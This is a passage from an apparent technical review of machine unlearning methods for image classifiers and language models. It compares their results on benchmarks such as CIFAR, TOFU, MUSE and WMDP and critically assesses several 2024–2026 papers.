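These experiments did not fully separate entanglement from memorization. Across the three CIFAR-10 sets with increasing entanglement, the average memorization score also rose, from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39, so memorization may explain part of the trend for most methods. It can't explain the results for relabeling, which does better on memorized images. The effect of memorization is clearer, because the most memorized of the three memorization sets was the hardest for most methods to remove, even though it had the lowest entanglement score, which should have made it easier.

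Zhao and colleagues used these findings to remove a forget set in stages. The set contained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of three levels of memorization. They removed all 3,000 images at once, in three random groups, or in three groups ordered from least to most memorized.

| ToW on CIFAR-10 | All at once | Three random groups | Three sorted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
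| NegGrad+ | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The random groups show that the gain came from the sorting, not from working in smaller steps. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorized group alone, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorized one. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best choice for all three groups, and its score rose from 0.86 to 0.92.

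Skipping the removal step for easy images saves a lot of time, because most images are easy. But those images still influence the weights, so this would not satisfy a request for exact removal. The scores are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers tuned each method's settings against a retrained network, which a real user would not have. Sorting the images by the network's average confidence in the right label during training gave similar gains, and this confidence takes much less computation to measure than memorization.

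Later evidence supports the effect of entanglement more directly than that of memorization. Dolgova and Stich cite two studies from 2025 and 2026 that also found removal harder when forgotten and retained data overlap, and their own experiments show where the damage occurs. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) reviews another study of image classifiers, in which Rizwan and colleagues linked the difficulty of unlearning single images to their closeness to the decision boundary, among other factors. The paper notes that such indicators are available only after unlearning, and proposes predicting difficulty beforehand from the model's internal mechanisms.

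### Damage to similar images

Overall accuracy can hide damage to the images most like the forgotten ones. Dolgova and Stich call this localized collateral forgetting. In linear regression with random noise in the labels, they calculate how much gradient ascent on one example x_f raises the expected squared error on a retained example x_q, compared with retraining:

$$\text{extra error}\approx c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q\cdot x_f)^2$$

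Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and c depends on x_f and on the number and size of the steps, but not on x_q. If all feature vectors have length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity. An example with a similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one has nine times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.3.

Further training on the retain set only partly repairs this. In a similar calculation for random relabeling, this training can restore the right outputs for the retained examples, but the model still makes errors on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones, because the random labels still bias it toward answers that a retrained model would not give.

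To test this in a deep network, Dolgova and Stich trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and removed half of the training images of couches. This is harder than removing a whole class, because the network should still recognize couches. The table gives the average percent accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Forgotten couches | Retained couches | New couches | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
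| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Random relabeling | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| SalUn | 67.2 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
| Local teacher | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would change without the forgotten examples, comes within 0.6 points of retraining on all new images but loses 17.6 points on new couches. After gradient ascent, the network's accuracy is almost the same on the forgotten couches as on the retained ones (first two columns), whereas retraining leaves a gap of 52 points. Gradient ascent has weakened the class as a whole, hardly distinguishing the forgotten images from the retained ones.

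The last row shows Dolgova and Stich's own method, Local Teacher Distillation. They train a small network, the teacher, on the retained images closest to the forget set and use it to predict probabilities for the forgotten images. The original network then trains on the retain set with its true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's probabilities imitate what a retrained network would predict, so they disturb predictions on neighboring images much less than random labels do.

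The choice of neighbors strongly affected accuracy on the forgotten couches. When the teacher trained on randomly chosen retained images, accuracy fell to 20.0%, compared with 47.4% for the retrained reference. When it trained on the closest images, the teacher itself labeled 47.9% of the forgotten couches correctly.

Averaged over four standard measures, including accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, Local Teacher Distillation differed from retraining by 2.4 points, and influence unlearning, the next best method, by 6.6. Random relabeling came closer to retraining on new images of couches, although each class has only 100 test images, so the difference is about seven images. Local Teacher Distillation took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 2 for gradient ascent, so it improves on earlier methods more in how closely it matches retraining than in speed. It works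 best when the forgotten images resemble one another, because a varied forget set may need several teachers.

### Choosing where to make the change

The methods above let the forget set decide which weights change most, without checking whether a layer can tolerate the change. Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, set the size of the update by layer. Their method, SRAGU, extends adaptive gradient unlearning (AGU), which takes larger steps for weights with larger squared gradients on the forget set. If R_j is that average squared gradient for weight j in layer l, SRAGU scales the step by

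$$R_j\,\nu_l,\qquad \nu_l=s\big(2(4-\xi_l)\big)\,s\big(2(\xi_l-2)\big),\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

divided by the largest such value in the network. The exponent ξ_l describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues of the layer's weight matrix, multiplied by its own transpose, become rarer with size. The researchers regard values between 2 and 4 as typical of a well-trained layer, lower ones as a sign of too little training and higher ones as a sign of overfitting. The factor ν is 0.78 for an exponent of 3 and 0.17 for an exponent of 4.8, so the second layer changes much less. In a ResNet-18, this moved most of the change into the middle layers, while AGU spread it almost evenly.

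Partohaghighi and colleagues report that SRAGU came closer to retraining than AGU and five other methods. After removing 30% of CIFAR-10, they compared each method's class probabilities with the retrained network's on every forgotten image and summed the differences over all classes. The largest sum for any image was 0.030 for SRAGU and 0.162 for AGU. SRAGU was about 15 times as fast as retraining, and AGU was about 23 times as fast.

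These figures are hard to trust. Different tables in the paper give the retrained network's accuracy as 68%, 74% or 91% when a deliberately difficult 10% of CIFAR-10 is removed from the same type of network. In the experiment with 30% removed, the retrained network reaches 93% on new images and the SRAGU network only 62%, which is hard to reconcile with their nearly identical predictions on the forget set. Several of the reported layer factors are above 0.9, although the formula can't give more than 0.78. The printed update rule also lowers the loss on the forget set, which would strengthen the network's memory of those examples, so the researchers presumably meant the opposite sign. Adjusting the update to each layer's stability is still a reasonable idea, but it needs a cleaner test.

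Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, choose units instead of layers, and they do so from activations alone. UnAct removes a whole class from a network and needs only some images of that class, without labels, gradients or retained data. In a ResNet-18, it works in rounds:

1. Run the forget images through the network and average the activation of each of the 512 channels in the last block.
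2. Select a fixed share of the channels, those with the highest averages.
3. Multiply the weights leading into and out of each selected channel by a factor γ below 1.
4. Repeat with the changed network, for up to 20 rounds.

The activations only determine which channels to weaken, and the lasting change is made to the weights. In a plain network with γ = 0.5, one round would cut a selected unit's contribution to a quarter of its previous value. A weakened channel also ranks lower in the next round, so later rounds mostly select new channels.

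The target is simpler than in the couch experiment, because a network retrained without a class never predicts that class. Muizz and colleagues compare each method's accuracy with the retrained network's, on the forgotten class and on the other classes, and add the two differences. With all images of the class available, the total on CIFAR-10 was 0.08 points for UnAct and 0.29 for SSD. On CIFAR-100, SSD did better, with 0.50 compared with 1.15 for UnAct.

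UnAct's main advantage is that it works with only a few images. With five images of a CIFAR-10 class, its distance from retraining was 0.21 points, while SSD's was 90 because SSD either ruined the network's accuracy on other classes or failed to remove the class. UnAct always changes a fixed share of the channels, whereas SSD's threshold can select almost any number of weights when the forget set is this small. Choosing a new SSD threshold from the range in the original paper reduced the distance only to 87.5. That range may have been too narrow, given how high the ratio can rise with five images.

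UnAct also has limits. After five successive removals on CIFAR-20 (CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes), its accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 70%. SSD's accuracy was 86%, but it no longer kept the earlier classes forgotten. In a vision transformer, selecting units by activation alone picked the wrong ones, so the researchers had to score each unit by its contribution to the class's output score. Even then, UnAct was 11.5 points from retraining, compared with 34 for SSD. UnAct can't remove half of a class and keep the rest, because it weakens the channels that respond to the class as a whole.

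As a trivial baseline for forgetting whole classes, Muizz and colleagues set the network's output score for the forgotten class to zero. This left every earlier layer unchanged, yet it matched retraining as well as any of the real methods did, with a distance of 0.09 points on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on CIFAR-20 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100.

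## Removing a subject or a skill from a language model

A developer can at least block a class in a classifier through its separate output score, but a language model has no such score for a subject like virology or arithmetic. It uses the same tokens for these subjects as for everything else, and it learned about them from a vast number of documents, most of which also contain other information. Nobody can list all these documents, so a subject has no exact forget set.

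Researchers instead train on a sample of text about the subject and rely on the removal extending to the rest of it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used biology papers and passages from online code collections to remove knowledge that could help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If the sample is too narrow, some of the dangerous knowledge stays, and if it is too broad, the model loses harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues left dangerous chemistry knowledge in the model because they were unsure that the benefit of removing it would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

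Most studies use one or more of three benchmarks:

- TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) uses a model fine-tuned on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and tests whether it can forget some of the authors and still answer questions about the others.
- MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests whether a model trained on the Harry Potter novels or on BBC News articles can lose both the wording and the content of those texts but keep related knowledge.
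- WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of several thousand expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry that approximate dangerous knowledge without revealing it.

Only WMDP tests removing a subject without an exact forget set. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers know exactly which texts to remove, so they can compare the unlearned model with one retrained without those texts.

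### Three losses

Gradient difference applies the idea behind NegGrad+ to text. It lowers the probability of the forget set and raises that of the retain set by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to text y after prompt x. The two averages are over the forget set and the retain set.

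The first term is gradient ascent, which has no built-in stopping point and makes equally strong updates on answers the model has already forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained this way soon lost their general abilities and produced gibberish. In the task of forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors, gradient ascent, with or without the retain term, came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step and then got much worse.

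Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. It replaces the first term with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where π_ref is the original model and β is a positive constant. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

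$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

This weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are the same. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, and training has cut the probability of each to 37% of its original value. The probability of the whole answer has fallen by a factor of e⁵⁰. With β = 0.1, the weight is about 0.013, so the example has almost no further influence. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple two-class model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

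On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's answers about the forgotten authors with those of a retrained model, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as success. When 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, only NPO with a retain term passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With a heavier retain term, it also passed at 50% and 90%. However, a high p-value only means that the test detected no clear difference, which is more likely when there are few questions, and there are only 40 when 1% of the authors are to be forgotten.

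The retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. This is probably because a retrained model still answers questions about unknown authors in fluent sentences but gets the details wrong. The retain term preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the details.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, works on activations instead of output probabilities. Its loss is

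$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{f}\,\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here h(x) is the activations at one chosen middle layer, h₀(x) is the original model's activations at that layer, u is a fixed random vector of length 1, and c and α are constants. Training pushes the activations on forget-set text toward a meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little usable information. It keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

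The table compares RMU with two methods developed for classifiers, all applied to the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B. Guessing gives 25% on each test.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |

RMU also worked on a model with 34 billion parameters, where accuracy on the biology questions fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU accuracy from 72.6% to 70.6%. Because RMU changes only three layers, it may hide the knowledge more than remove it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. This makes relearning tests especially important for this method.

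### Calculating the change directly

Two methods published in August 2026 calculate the change to the weights with a formula instead of training the model to forget. In *QR-Erase*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) still need some training to measure what to remove. They fine-tune the model on the forget set and on the retain set with LoRA, a technique that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. This gives two matrices per layer, T_f and T_r, which record how the weights change for each set. A standard matrix factorization (pivoted QR) then finds the main directions of both. The edit to layer ℓ is

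$$W^{\ell}\leftarrow W^{\ell}-\big(I-Q_r^{\ell}Q_r^{\ell\top}\big)\,T_f^{\ell}$$

where the columns of Q_r are the directions of T_r. The bracket removes everything the forget matrix has in common with the retain matrix, and the edit subtracts what is left.

A second version edits only some of the layers. Lizzo and Heck calculate each layer's share of the total change for the forget set and edit the layers whose share is at least average:

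$$E_\ell=\frac{\lVert T_f^{\ell}\rVert_F}{\sum_{j}\lVert T_f^{j}\rVert_F}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{L}$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and L is the number of layers considered. If four layers have norms of 1, 2, 4 and 5, their shares are 8%, 17%, 33% and 42%. The average is 25%, so the method edits the last two layers.

Lizzo and Heck used both versions to remove arithmetic from Llama-3-70B while trying to preserve MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems.

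| Llama-3-70B | Arithmetic | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5% | 50.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 8.4% | 22.5% | 78.8% |
| QR-Erase, all layers | 81.3% | 47.5% | 78.0% |
| QR-Erase, selected layers | 20.3% | 48.1% | 79.1% |

Editing fewer layers removed far more of the skill. This is surprising because the second version makes only some of the first version's edits. Lizzo and Heck conclude that the skill is concentrated in the selected layers, but that would explain only why the other edits are unnecessary, not why they prevent forgetting. Edits in different layers may partly cancel out, as deletions can when layers interact. A comparison with randomly chosen layers would help settle this, but the paper does not include one.

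The drop of only 2.4 points on MATH is also puzzling, because a model that gets four out of five arithmetic questions wrong should struggle with harder problems that require calculation. The edit may have damaged the model's ability to answer questions in the arithmetic test's format more than its ability to calculate.

Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, need no training at all. They run the forget set and the retain set through the model once and record the inputs to one weight matrix W, the last matrix in a layer's feed-forward step. They then look for an addition P that shifts the matrix's outputs by a chosen amount on forget-set tokens and leaves them alone on retain-set tokens:

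$$\min_P\;\frac{w_r}{r}\lVert PX_r\rVert_F^2+\frac{w_f}{s}\lVert PX_f-D\rVert_F^2+\mu\lVert P\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of X_r and X_f are the inputs for the r retained and s forgotten tokens, D contains the desired shifts, and w_r, w_f and μ are positive constants. The last term keeps the edit small. This is a least-squares problem with a single exact solution:

$$P=\frac{w_f}{s}DX_f^{\top}\left(\frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^{\top}+\frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^{\top}+\mu I\right)^{-1}$$

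If a token to be forgotten and a token to be retained produce the same input, any P shifts both outputs equally, so the method can only trade off forgetting one against retaining the other.

For TOFU and MUSE, the shift lowers the score of the token that should come next in the forgotten text. The shift is larger for tokens that are more distinctive of the forget set. A token that makes up 1% of the forget set and 0.1% of the retain set gets 90% of the full shift, and one that is equally common in both gets none. For WMDP, where the model only has to choose a letter, the shift is a fixed random direction, as in RMU.

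To pick the layers, Batorski and colleagues measure how strongly each one pushes the model toward the forgotten tokens:

$$S_\ell=\frac{\sum_j\alpha_j\,w_{g_j}\!\cdot o_{\ell,j}}{\sum_j\alpha_j}-\frac1r\sum_i w_{h_i}\!\cdot o_{\ell,i}$$

Here o is the output of the layer's feed-forward step, and w_{g_j} and w_{h_i} are the directions that raise the scores of the correct next tokens in the forget set and the retain set. The weight α_j is the token's distinctiveness. The researchers choose the number of layers separately, take the run of that many neighboring layers with the highest average score, and edit one matrix in each layer.

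This method selected the last four to six layers of the model in every TOFU and MUSE experiment, so a simple rule of editing the last few layers would have led to the same choice. The chosen layers scored higher than the same number of early or randomly placed layers on all four tasks, although the researchers drew the random layers only once. The score used to choose layers measures a layer's direct effect on the output, which may favor late layers. For WMDP, Batorski and colleagues did not use the score and instead edited layer 8, because earlier work on methods like RMU had used layers in that range.

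Because the solution is a formula, each example's contribution to the edit can also be calculated exactly. On TOFU, this contribution depended mostly on how much distinctive content the answer contained (rank correlation 0.85) and hardly at all on how well the model had learned the answer (below 0.1).

### How good the 2026 results are

In its own paper's comparisons, GROM has the highest combined score for forgetting and remaining ability on all three benchmarks. On WMDP, the edit took 0.2 minutes, compared with 20 to 24 minutes for methods that train the model.

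However, the combined score rewards a model for forgetting more than a retrained model does. With 10% of the TOFU authors forgotten, GROM scores 0.75 and the retrained model 0.70. The retrained model's answers about the forgotten authors overlap with the original answers by 38%, compared with 22% for GROM's. The retrained model's overlap remains because some of its guesses are right and the sentences are similar. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model, comes closer to the retrained model at 35%, but keeps slightly less general ability.

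Results for the older methods also vary widely between papers. On the same TOFU task, Lizzo and Heck found that NPO lowered the utility score, which combines nine measures of performance on other questions, from 0.62 to 0.23. Batorski and colleagues found a drop from 0.60 to 0.57. Gradient difference scored 0 in one paper and 0.59 in the other. Differences in models and training settings therefore matter at least as much as the choice of method, and a small lead over a competitor is weak evidence that a method is better.

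On WMDP, GROM reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the biology questions from 73% to 29%, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy from 65% to 55%. SimNPO reduced biology accuracy to 25% and MMLU accuracy to 44%. The comparison leaves out RMU, a 2024 method that reduced MMLU accuracy by at most two points in three other models, so RMU may still be better on this benchmark.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a slightly better result than RMU on the computer-security questions. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by 0.9 points. But it changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights can recover the knowledge by turning the method off.

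### Damage to related knowledge

After RMU, Zephyr-7B did about as well as before on MMLU's college biology and computer science questions, but much worse on virology and computer security. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, which contains little that helps distinguish dangerous from harmless knowledge in these fields. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them because using text so similar to the forget set tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.

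MUSE measures damage to related knowledge directly. In its Books version, the model should forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it knows from a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much the model's output overlaps with the correct text or answers.

| MUSE Books | Reciting the novels | Questions on the novels | Questions on the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
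| Original | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| GROM | 2.4 | 36.9 | 65.6 |

NPO removed all measured knowledge of the novels and most of the related knowledge. GROM kept almost all the related knowledge, but also more knowledge of the novels than a retrained model would have. GROM did worse on the News version, where its score on questions about the retained articles fell from 54.3 to 26.4, lower than NPO's 37.6 and SimNPO's 39.7.

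On TOFU, the utility score can hide such losses. With 5% of the authors forgotten, GROM's utility score was 0.62, the same as the original model's, because gains on other parts of the score offset a drop in the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. That overlap fell from 93% to 72% for questions about real authors and from 98% to 83% for the invented authors that were meant to be kept. SimNPO's overlap was higher for real authors, at 90%, but only 54% for the remaining invented ones.

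### Whether knowing the location helps

If developers knew which weights stored knowledge of a subject, they could change those and leave the rest alone. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on single facts. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer completes the sentence correctly. It then restores the original activations at a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In one case, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some activations raised it to 0.5, that would recover 0.499 of the lost 0.922, a tracing effect of 54%.

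The researchers then replaced each fact with a false one by editing a single layer, and repeated this at different layers. They used ROME, a method that makes a small, calculated change to one feed-forward matrix. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

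One reason is that there was little variation to explain. At every layer tested except the last, the edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. But the finding also held for other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering its probability. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

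Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Causal tracing also works on activations, so like a probe it shows where information passes through the network, not which weights hold it. Their results are strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer for replacing a fact. They are less informative about removal, because an edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer, even if the old fact is still in the weights.

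In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues used gradients to find a more useful location. They studied 442 paragraphs from the training data that GPT-Neo-125M could complete word for word from the first 50 tokens. Adapting the objective from Maini and colleagues' search for single units, they raised the loss on one memorized paragraph and penalized any change in the model's output on a batch of other paragraphs. They then trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. This removed more of the memorized text than training all the weights, and disturbed the other paragraphs less. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work.

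The largest gradients were spread over several layers, but one attention head in an early layer stood out. It attends mostly to rare words, which could help the model recognize a particular paragraph. However, the experiment does not prove that the chosen weights store the text. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on the objective, so changing these weights was bound to work better than changing random ones over a few small steps. Such an effect may be all that removal requires, but Stoehr and colleagues found it hard to remove memorized paragraphs without changing others, and their model is tiny by current standards.

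*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that causal tracing finds the wrong components to edit. When a model answers which sport an athlete plays, some feed-forward layers first add the sport to the activations for the athlete's name (lookup). Later components then move it to the position where the model writes its answer (extraction). Causal tracing tends to identify the extraction components because they directly affect the output. If an edit blocks only extraction, the sport is still in the activations, and a differently worded question may bring it out.

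The researchers found the lookup layers by fitting probes for the athlete's sport and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then trained the model to give a different sport, changing only the feed-forward steps in these layers. After this edit, the forgotten answers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B were harder to recover through multiple-choice questions or further training than after edits guided by tracing. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than training the whole model. The comparison also included edits to random components and random feed-forward layers with the same number of weights, so the advantage did not come just from changing fewer weights or from choosing feed-forward layers.

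This does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because many layers can be edited to change an answer, but fewer can be edited to remove the information behind it. The method also depends on facts having a simple structure. Probes need a few fixed answers, such as three sports, and the researchers needed a more laborious analysis for other facts. Virology consists of thousands of connected facts and methods, and a skill may share its units with other skills, as in Michaud and colleagues' networks, so a subject or skill may have no lookup layers.

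More recent evidence is divided. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected parts of a language model removed knowledge as effectively as changing parts chosen by localization. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that the choice of layers did matter when removing knowledge about people from models that process both images and text. Applying NPO only to the highest-ranked feed-forward layers removed much of this knowledge and preserved most other knowledge. When NPO was applied to random layers, the model forgot the people only when it lost other knowledge too. But the attention layers, which also had a strong tracing effect, were almost useless for removal, so tracing alone would again have been an unreliable way to choose layers.

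A location found in the original model may also be out of date before the removal is complete. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that the components involved in a skill can shift substantially as training changes the weights, especially for skills that depend mainly on attention. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the location of knowledge as only one input in deciding which weights to update, and considers whether to revise that choice during unlearning.

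## Training a network so that knowledge can be removed later

Removing knowledge of a subject from a network is hard partly because ordinary training spreads that knowledge over weights the model also needs for other things. A developer can decide before training which weights will hold certain information, then delete those weights later. SISA does this with separate models that exchange no information. More recent methods use a single network and reserve only part of it for the removable information, so the rest can still learn general patterns from most of the data.

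### Reserving units for individual examples

After their search for critical units, Maini and colleagues tried reserving units for individual training images. Their method, example-tied dropout, adapts dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. It has four steps:

1. In each layer, choose a fixed share of the units to stay active for every image.
2. Assign each training image a small, fixed set of the remaining units.
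3. When an image comes up in training, switch on the shared units and the image's own units, and leave the others off.
4. After training, switch off every unit that is not shared.

Features that help with many images can build up in the shared units. An image's own units are active every time the network trains on that image and rarely otherwise, so details that help only with that image can build up there. Maini and colleagues tested the method in a ResNet-9 trained with 10% of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after switching off the units reserved for individual images. For mislabeled images, accuracy means the share to which the network gave their wrong training labels.

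| Dataset | Mislabeled training images | Clean training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the remaining 3.1% is close to what chance would produce. If a network misclassifies 17% of images and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it gives an image any particular wrong label about 2% of the time. Limited capacity does not explain the result, because networks with ordinary dropout or with most of their weights removed still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels.

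Most of the clean images that the network lost were atypical, ambiguous or wrongly labeled in the original dataset. Test accuracy still rose, probably because losing 5,000 wrong labels helped more than losing the atypical examples hurt. Accuracy on clean training images was 8 points higher than on new images, so the shared units had kept some information about individual clean images. With more shared units, the network kept more of both the clean and the mislabeled images. Raising the share of these units from 10% to 60% of each layer increased accuracy on clean training images from 84.2% to 93.0%, and on wrong labels from 2.9% to 4.9%.

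Maini and colleagues switched off all the reserved units at once, so their method is de-memorization. A layer has far fewer channels than there are training images, so many images share reserved units, and removing one image's units would affect others. For image classifiers, *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) avoids this by storing a separate key for each training example. The developer can delete a key to make the classifier forget that example.

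### Gradient routing

To isolate a subject instead of single examples, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights each piece of text can change. Training normally computes gradients backward from the output, and each unit's gradient is a sum over the units that use its activation. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a factor α that depends on the training text:

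$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here L is the loss, v is a unit's activation, and u runs over the activations computed directly from v. With α = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. Setting α to 0 blocks the gradient at that point. α does not affect how the network computes its prediction, so the whole network can process a text, but training on that text changes only the weights its gradients reach.

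The researchers first tried this in a 28-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set consisted of stories containing words such as "forest" or "tree", about 20% of the data. They added new units to some layers and trained the model from scratch. For chosen tokens in the forget stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original units in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that mainly the new units learned from those tokens. They then deleted the new units and repaired the model with a few training steps on other stories.

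Filtering the forest stories out of training gave the most durable removal when all of them were labeled, but gradient routing removed more when some were not. Both methods treated unlabeled forest stories as ordinary training data, but with filtering, the whole model learns from them. Gradient routing also raised the loss on the retained stories, and this increase grew with the amount of routed data.

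Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. The labeled stories create features for forests in the new units. These units are also active on unlabeled forest stories and help predict them, which leaves less for the original units to learn. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers restricted the gradients for the token "California" to a single dimension of the activations in the middle layers of a 303-million-parameter model. Tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although the researchers had not restricted their gradients. Absorption makes up for missing labels, but it also prevents the developer from specifying exactly which related knowledge will be removed.

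In the study's largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from the WMDP forget set and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 repair steps on web text and brief retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text, which correspond to about 20% and 3% higher perplexity. The removal was therefore selective only after repair, and its effect on biology was moderate.

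### Memorization sinks

A model can break in this way because the remaining units have learned to rely on the deleted ones. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary sentence is 10 and the reserved units contribute 2. Training then adjusts the other units to contribute 8, so deleting the reserved units leaves an output of 8. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) call this co-adaptation in *Memorization Sinks*. They found it in a model where repeated stories updated only one group of units and all other stories updated only a second group. The longer they trained the model, the more its loss on new stories rose when they deleted the first group. Even before the deletion, the model was worse than one trained normally, because the second group had learned nothing from the repeated stories.

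An alternative, memorization sinks, adapts example-tied dropout to text. Some units are reserved as sinks, and a fixed rule uses each training text's identifier to select some of them. The model predicts the text using the shared units and the selected sinks, and the gradients update both. All other sinks are off. Because each sink is off for most texts, the shared units cannot learn to depend on it.

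The method does not limit what the shared units can memorize, but between repetitions of a text, training on many other texts overwrites some of the details they learned from it. The text's sinks are active on fewer of those other texts, so they keep more of these details. Once the sinks predict the text well, the gradient is small, so the shared units relearn little of what they lost.

Ghosal and colleagues first trained a model on 100 children's stories, repeated 128 times each, and 20,000 others. Switching off the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. The loss on new stories was about the same as with standard training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. These models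 also did at least as well on new stories as models trained on each story only once, so they had still learned general patterns from the repetitions.

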